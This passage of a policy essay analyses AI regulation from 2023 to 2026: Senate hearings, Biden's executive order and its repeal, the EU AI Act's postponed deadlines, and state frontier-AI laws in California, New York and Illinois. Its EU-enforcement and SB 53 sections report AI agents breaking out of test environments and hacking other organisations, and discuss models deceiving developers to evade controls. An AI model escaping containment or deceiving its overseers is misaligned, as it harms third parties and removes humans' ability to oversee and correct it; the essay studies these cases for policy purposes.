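Altman himself made the clearest request for ambitious policy. At the hearing on May 16, 2023, he proposed a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He also wanted independent audits and safety standards that a model would have to meet before release, including a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before release like the one for new drugs, and an agency able to recall products.

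Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a licence. The law firm Pillsbury counted him and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the main dissenter among the witnesses. She wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

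There was no finished proposal, although this looked very much like Kingdon's three streams meeting, with a worried public, senators from both parties and a leading company all in favour. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, said she could not imagine what kind of licensing scheme would cover something so vast. Altman replied that the licence was meant only for models much more capable than those of the time, and that these might take a long time to arrive. Congress would therefore have had to write a law for systems that did not exist, using a capability threshold that nobody had defined.

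The senators were also worried about different things. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he had not said what his worst fear was. John Kennedy, a Republican, did ask the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI to kill everyone, but other senators used their time on song rights, local newspapers and polling places. This range of concerns gave almost every senator a reason to want some AI law, but no reason to agree on which one.

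Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, responded with more consultation. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes nine off-the-record "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023, which drew on more than 150 experts. The forums led to a 31-page roadmap, published on May 15, 2024, one day short of a year after Altman's testimony. Its largest specific request was $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* calls the roadmap light on specific regulation.

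On artificial general intelligence, the roadmap asked Senate committees to agree on a better definition, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. It also asked for frameworks for deciding when a powerful AI system should be subject to export controls, or classified the way nuclear weapons information is. These proposals took catastrophic risk seriously, but they only called for further work. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reported some praise from industry, including from the head of IBM.

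Schumer told the Senate that Congress had chosen to act "before it was too late" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). The forums may well have taught senators a great deal, but they also used up the months when public attention was highest. ML Strategies already thought a comprehensive AI law was unlikely before that Congress ended, and none passed.

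### The voluntary commitments

The White House moved faster because it did not need anyone's vote. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies, and on July 21 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of public promises. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and publish what the systems could and could not do. They would also protect their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to run a copy.

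The list did not specify a test result bad enough to stop a release, and no official could block it. But the promises carried some legal risk. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might treat a broken public promise as deception.

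The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on the way.

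### The October 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Its most important provision for catastrophic risk concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such threats, which include both misuse and loss of control: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

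The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, who held the model weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The department could decide which models to cover, but until it did, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

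A threshold of this kind is easier to apply than the one Altman proposed, because a company can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it starts but may not discover what the model can do until afterwards. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This applied to clusters in a single data centre, joined by fast networking, that could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the reporting threshold for models. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so it would take longer, but the government would at least have known who could train a reportable model within weeks.

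The reporting rules required only disclosure. A company might have had to tell the Commerce Department that its model had done alarmingly well on a bioweapons test, but the rules gave the department no power to keep the model off the market. Altman had asked for a licence that the government could revoke, and the pause letter's signatories had called for a moratorium.

Biden's use of an executive order largely explains the gap. An order needs only the president's signature, so Biden did not have to win a House majority or overcome a Senate filibuster. But a president can only use powers that Congress has already granted. Biden's lawyers based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial capacity for national defence. They used a law on economic emergencies for planned rules on foreigners who rent American computing power. Neither law would have let him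 create a licensing agency like the one Graham described.

The next president can revoke an order as easily as it was issued, with one signature. A statute is harder to pass but also harder to repeal, because its supporters can block repeal by holding one chamber of Congress. Biden's advisers presumably understood this, and according to the AGORA text, they also promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress passed none, so only the temporary order was left.

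### The repeal and what survived

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists the provision as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, one item in a long list. The revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the old order, so a second Trump order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review all of those actions immediately and to prepare a new action plan.

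The reporting duty lost its legal basis, but measures that did not depend on the order fared better. The companies' voluntary commitments were promises to the public, so Trump could not revoke them. The US AI Safety Institute also survived, as Downs would have expected. The Biden administration had announced this Commerce Department testing body in the same week as the order, and the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

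The window had been narrowing for some time before the election closed it. *2024 AI Recap* (Robusto and Haykel, 2024) describes AI leaders retreating during 2024 from their earlier support for regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* finds early signs late in Biden's term that the government saw its main role as enabling the industry. Public concern about extinction had also fallen since 2023. Dependence on the technology probably had little to do with the repeal of the reporting duty, which fell on a handful of companies and took nothing away from people who used AI.

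### Was the window too small?

Seven weeks before the repeal, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates had misjudged the whole period and that the window "was too small for the ambitions thrown at it". His evidence included the threat to Biden's order and the defeat of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. Britain was an exception. The EU had also passed its AI Act, but he doubted how far that law would reach. He was not convinced that two years of advocacy had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

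Leicht blamed this partly on trying to regulate dangers that had not yet appeared. To justify strict rules, advocates had to describe frightening scenarios, and their hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. He thought this had already happened with AI-designed pathogens. Some officials came away with an exaggerated sense of urgency, and advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested the risk at that time was limited. Such rules also impose burdens immediately, while their benefit is avoiding a disaster, perhaps years later.

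The other problem, a political one, was that advocates took on allies whose aims they did not fully share, and acquired those allies' enemies. The fight over SB 1047 also brought opponents together, so they would already know one another and which arguments worked the next time a bill came up. Leicht would have preferred to focus on bodies like the AI Safety Institutes during the window, because they met much less resistance and could build up expertise and credibility for a later one.

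The repeal bears out his warning about the order, but it is weaker evidence that advocates asked for too much. The order was mild, and Trump revoked it anyway. A narrower one would have been just as easy to revoke. Waiting would also have had drawbacks. In May 2023 the head of OpenAI was volunteering to have his company licensed, but by the end of 2024 industry leaders were backing away from regulation. Advocates who waited for a better moment might have faced a richer and less cooperative industry, and opponents would presumably have organised against the first binding bill whenever it came.

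On a more favourable reading, the period produced institutions and drafts for others to use. Leicht accepts the point about institutions, and the American institute's survival supports it. But an institute with no legal powers can test only what companies agree to show it, so it only partly substitutes for the licence that Altman described.

The reporting threshold is the best evidence that the drafts mattered. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as did the narrower law that California passed in 2025. The order's definition therefore remained in use after the order was repealed, and state legislators did not have to start from scratch as Hirono did. The licensing proposal had no comparable success, perhaps because nobody in 2023 had worked it out in the same detail.

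Leicht conceded that his conclusion depends on what comes next. If 2023 was the only chance, he wrote, advocates should have pushed harder. If AI's dangers grow gradually and cause smaller harms along the way, there will be better moments to act, but he acknowledged that some serious scholars expect sudden jumps with no large warning shot. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he later forecast another brief policy window just after the midterm elections, when the issue's salience would be rising but no proposal for addressing it would yet be popular.

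## The EU AI Act and its postponed deadlines

The European Union was already debating an AI bill when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law, similar to those for toys and lifts. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and put most of its requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. This approach made sense for products with one purpose but suited chatbots poorly, because a chatbot's developer cannot know whether a customer will use it for a high-risk task.

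Member states had started discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, but the chatbot made the question urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in November, a few weeks before the negotiations ended, their governments circulated a paper proposing that these developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising AI start-up, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had argued against the rules. In December negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

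The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most other regulators had issued. Part of the difference from Washington is probably that members of the European Parliament could add a chapter to a bill that was already two years old, whereas US senators had only Altman's outline of a licensing agency.

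### What the Act requires of the most powerful models

All developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives two examples of such risk, misuse that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and loss of control over an autonomous model.

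A model falls into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also add models below the threshold because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Developers who publish a model's weights under an open licence are excused from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

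The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request information, access a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Unlike officials under Biden's order, it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. But developers do not need its permission before releasing a model, so the Act is not a licensing system.

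### The code of practice

The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate risk assessment. It leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with nearly 1,000 interested parties. The code was due on May 2, 2025, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the experts submitted it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

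Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but the European Commission says most of the relevant developers did. The code is stronger than the White House's voluntary commitments because it is backed by a binding law. A company that rejects the code still has the same legal duties, and the AI Office can consider a company's adherence to the code when setting a fine.

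For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone. It held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers instead, and it still prefers them.

### The Digital Omnibus

By then European politicians had become more worried about falling behind the United States and China. A 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the burden of EU technology rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act.

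The European Commission responded on November 19, 2025, with its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act by tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, depending on the type of system. Without that confirmation, they would have applied on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028.

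Parliament and the member states kept those final dates but dropped the link to standards, so the rules can no longer start earlier. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
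| The same duties for models already on the market by then | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce these duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

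The long delays therefore affect rules meant mainly to prevent discrimination, faulty products and similar harms. The deadlines for the rules that deal with catastrophic risk did not change.

Not every change weakened the Act. The amendments added a ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also put the AI Office in charge of supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and let it inspect premises and impose daily penalties. But companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, now only have to take steps to support that understanding.

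This pattern may exist because the high-risk rules affect very many ordinary businesses, while the systemic-risk rules affect a handful of developers. That would fit the idea that entrenchment protects some uses of AI from regulation more than others. But the pattern could also have arisen because the code of practice was ready in time and the high-risk standards were not.

### Enforcement since August 2026

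So far, the Commission has used its powers over general-purpose models only to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

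Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked on September 11 about the incidents, called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. "Fully enforced" was correct for general-purpose models but an overstatement for the Act as a whole, because the EU had postponed the high-risk rules only weeks earlier.

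dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. On November 6 the AI Office sent them further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents is of limited use in such cases.

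Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on December 6.

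Any proceedings would face a legal difficulty, because the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think this exempts models still in testing. A European Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. Before any of these incidents, the Commission had also pointed out that developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks arising from a model's development, which suggests that some duties begin before release.

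The disagreement matters because a model could evade human control while still inside the company, before it is sold. If the exemption covers that stage, the Act would apply only after the most dangerous moment may already have passed.

### Should the rules have waited?

The usual case for postponement is that the EU wrote rules before anyone knew how to comply with them. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard, a firm selling software that ranks job applicants has to work out how accurate the law requires the software to be, and may have to rebuild it when the standard is published. Regulators in different countries may also interpret the same requirement differently. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, EU lawmakers cited late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and concluded that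 keeping the original date would impose unjustified extra costs.

A broader version of this argument is that early rules fit the technology badly whether or not standards exist. This follows from the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and the AI Act is fairly good evidence for it. Legislators had to rework the 2021 draft for general-purpose models within about two years. The research exemption makes sense for a toy, which cannot hurt a child before it leaves the factory, but much less sense for an AI agent that can reach the internet during a test.

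However, a bad fit is a reason to amend a rule, and delay alone does not improve it. Lawmakers also had an alternative to delay, which the EU had used for the general-purpose rules. The duties in those rules were as vague as the high-risk ones, and the EU dealt with this by having experts write a code to a deadline. The experts finished it ten weeks late.

The argument against postponement is that it rewards delay. Employees of the companies subject to the standards do much of the drafting, and those companies have less reason to hurry if late standards lead to late rules. Firms that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches. The final law reduces the problem by setting fixed dates, so a late standard no longer postpones the rules automatically, but lawmakers have already moved the dates once and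 could do so again.

The postponement also gives existing practices more time to become entrenched before the rules apply. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Union made clear that a company that sells a single unit in time can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The Act already had an exemption of this kind, but the amendments gave companies up to 16 more months to qualify for it. A company could therefore release its applicant-ranking software in November 2027 and have a reason to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make it fairer.

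Software usually changes more often than machinery, so many products may lose the exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. Systems for private buyers have no such end date, which makes the exemption a more serious consequence of postponement than the delay itself.

### A statute compared with an executive order

The same surge of concern led to Biden's order and the AI Act's general-purpose rules, and both then faced a political turn against regulation. Trump ended the order with one signature, while changing the AI Act took eight months, a vote in the Parliament and the agreement of the member states. The rules for the most powerful models remained intact. Because the changes required agreement, supporters of regulation could also get something in return, such as the new ban on sexual images.

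The comparison is imperfect because the EU had no change of leadership as abrupt as the American one in January 2025. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed the amendments. A US statute might also have been less durable than the European one if the president had declined to enforce it.

Weak enforcement could also undermine the AI Act. Even with every article in place, the Commission can choose not to open a case, and it has reasons to hesitate. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

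Long phase-in periods are another weakness. Nobody had yet benefited from the high-risk rules when the EU postponed them, so there were few people to defend them. By contrast, the rules for general-purpose AI already had a staffed office and companies that had signed a code of practice.

The statute also took much longer. Biden signed his order eleven months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect after 32 months and became enforceable after 44. The order was revoked before the EU's duties took effect, so for just over six months in 2025 neither set of duties applied.

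## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress never passed the licensing law that Altman asked for, but California's legislature passed a bill with similar aims, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed it, then signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that closely follow SB 53. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure, though Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028.

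### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

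The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down promptly every copy under its control. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The state attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to stop a violation. No official would have had to approve a release, so the bill would not have created a licensing system. Because some duties began before training, it would have applied at a stage that the EU's AI Act may not cover.

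The bill would also have required developers shutting down a model to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. That was probably a minor concern in 2024, but a shutdown power becomes harder to use as hospitals and utilities come to rely on a model.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and the Assembly majority was six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes a letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Newsom also objected that the bill judged models by their size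 and ignored small models in risky settings.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get, because companies choose what to disclose. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. These are persuasive reasons to make companies disclose what they know, but less persuasive reasons to ban a release, because a regulator still needs some evidence to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

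### The California report and the lesson of the internet

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17, 2025. It favoured public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents, but did not endorse any bill.

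They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one evaluation. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This evidence made it harder to call the risk purely hypothetical, although it consisted of test results and precautions rather than cases of actual harm.

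The report warns that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely" and bases this claim mainly on the history of the internet. The internet's designers built its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were worried about computer security by 1976, when an article documented 339 computer-related crimes from a single year. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day.

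The Morris worm was a widely reported warning shot. A court convicted Morris under an existing law, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. The internet then became a commercial technology involving many more companies, users and governments, and by 2002 the flaws were effectively locked in. Entrenchment closed this window, and fading attention was at most part of the reason. Governments worry far more about cybersecurity now than in 1988, but they cannot easily rebuild the network.

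The comparison has some weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues do not identify a law that Congress could have passed in 1988 to fix the problem. Changing a network protocol requires many independent organisations to make compatible changes. But only a few companies train frontier models, and they replace them often, so a government could apply a new rule to the next model. The report acknowledges that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its deployment. The comparison's lesson probably applies better to AI agents, which many firms may connect using shared conventions that later prove unsafe.

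The report's figures for the cost of the missed opportunity are also hard to reconcile. It puts the damage at "millions of dollars" a year but consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. In any case, better protocols would have prevented only some of those losses.

### What California gave up

Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), exactly a year after his veto. The act cites the expert report in its findings. A California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors, so some advocates of regulation backed the milder approach.

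Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, but the two also differ in who sets the standard. SB 1047 would have required companies to meet a legal standard of safety. SB 53 instead requires each large developer to publish its own "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and lets the state fine it for breaking its own rules. Because the law sets no minimum level of safety, a company can reduce its legal risk by writing a vague framework that is hard to violate. Public criticism may discourage companies from promising too little.

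SB 53 dropped SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and audits, along with the attorney general's power to seek damages for violations and a planned state board that would have approved updates to the computing threshold. It also lowered the maximum fine. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost a developer 10 percent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. Under SB 53, the limit is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework.

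SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, although Newsom had objected to judging models by size. This suggests that SB 1047's requirements troubled him more than its criteria for which models to cover.

A less visible difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is which incidents companies must report. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own, or a company's controls failed, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 generally requires one only if someone has been killed or injured or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, as happened in the summer of 2026, SB 1047 would probably have required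 a report, but SB 53 might not. The state could therefore miss a warning that might justify stronger rules.

SB 53 requires large developers to deal with risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks. This gives officials some information about models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

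### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill three months before Newsom signed SB 53. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports a near-unanimous Senate vote on June 12, 2025. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

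Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original text and copies much of SB 53. It drops the release ban and takes effect on January 1, 2027, instead of 90 days after the original became law.

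New York's law still goes further than SB 53. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including further reporting requirements, without a new vote in the legislature. This power may matter more than the deadline if the office outlasts public attention, as Downs would expect.

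Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which its House passed unanimously in May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*) and Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

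The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that these audits check whether a company follows its own standards. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows an inadequate framework. Still, audits should make it harder for a company to publish careful rules and quietly ignore them. California's audits would have started two years earlier.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so the requirement is only a little like a licence. Neither state restored a power to stop a dangerous model.

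| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 1047 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
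| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Annual, from 2026 | No | No | No | Annual, from 2028 |
| Liability to the state | Fines and damages | Fines | Fines | Fines | Fines |
| Power to stop a model | Release ban, court orders and a required ability to shut down | None | Release ban and court orders | None | None |
| Maximum fine for main safety violations | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

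The three surviving laws in the table also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of them stops victims from suing under other laws.

### Attempts at preemption

Federal preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, could undo much of this. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed using the federal budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, by withholding money from those that did. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1. The amendment to remove it came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The vote shows how little support there was for removing state rules without replacing them, but not that 99 senators supported rules on catastrophic risk. A second attempt to attach preemption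 to unrelated legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on lawsuits and financial pressure. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the offending laws within 90 days, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described that review as stalled in May.

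Pressure may still have worked in Colorado, which had a broader law on AI in decisions such as hiring. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law, and that the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

In its framework of March 20, 2026, the White House then asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Such a law would probably override much of SB 53. The framework itself did not override any state law, and Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported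 that a bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page House draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. These requirements were stricter than anything the states had enacted, but they would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

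Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. A Senate draft also contains preemption clauses. In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should strengthen her position.

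It matters whether a federal AI law sets a minimum or a maximum standard, because a maximum would prevent states from setting stronger rules. Bommasani and colleagues cite tobacco, where weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts. A federal maximum on AI could be an improvement when it passed and an obstacle a year later. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, made a similar point about the proposed three-year limit: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

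### Do state laws keep the window open?

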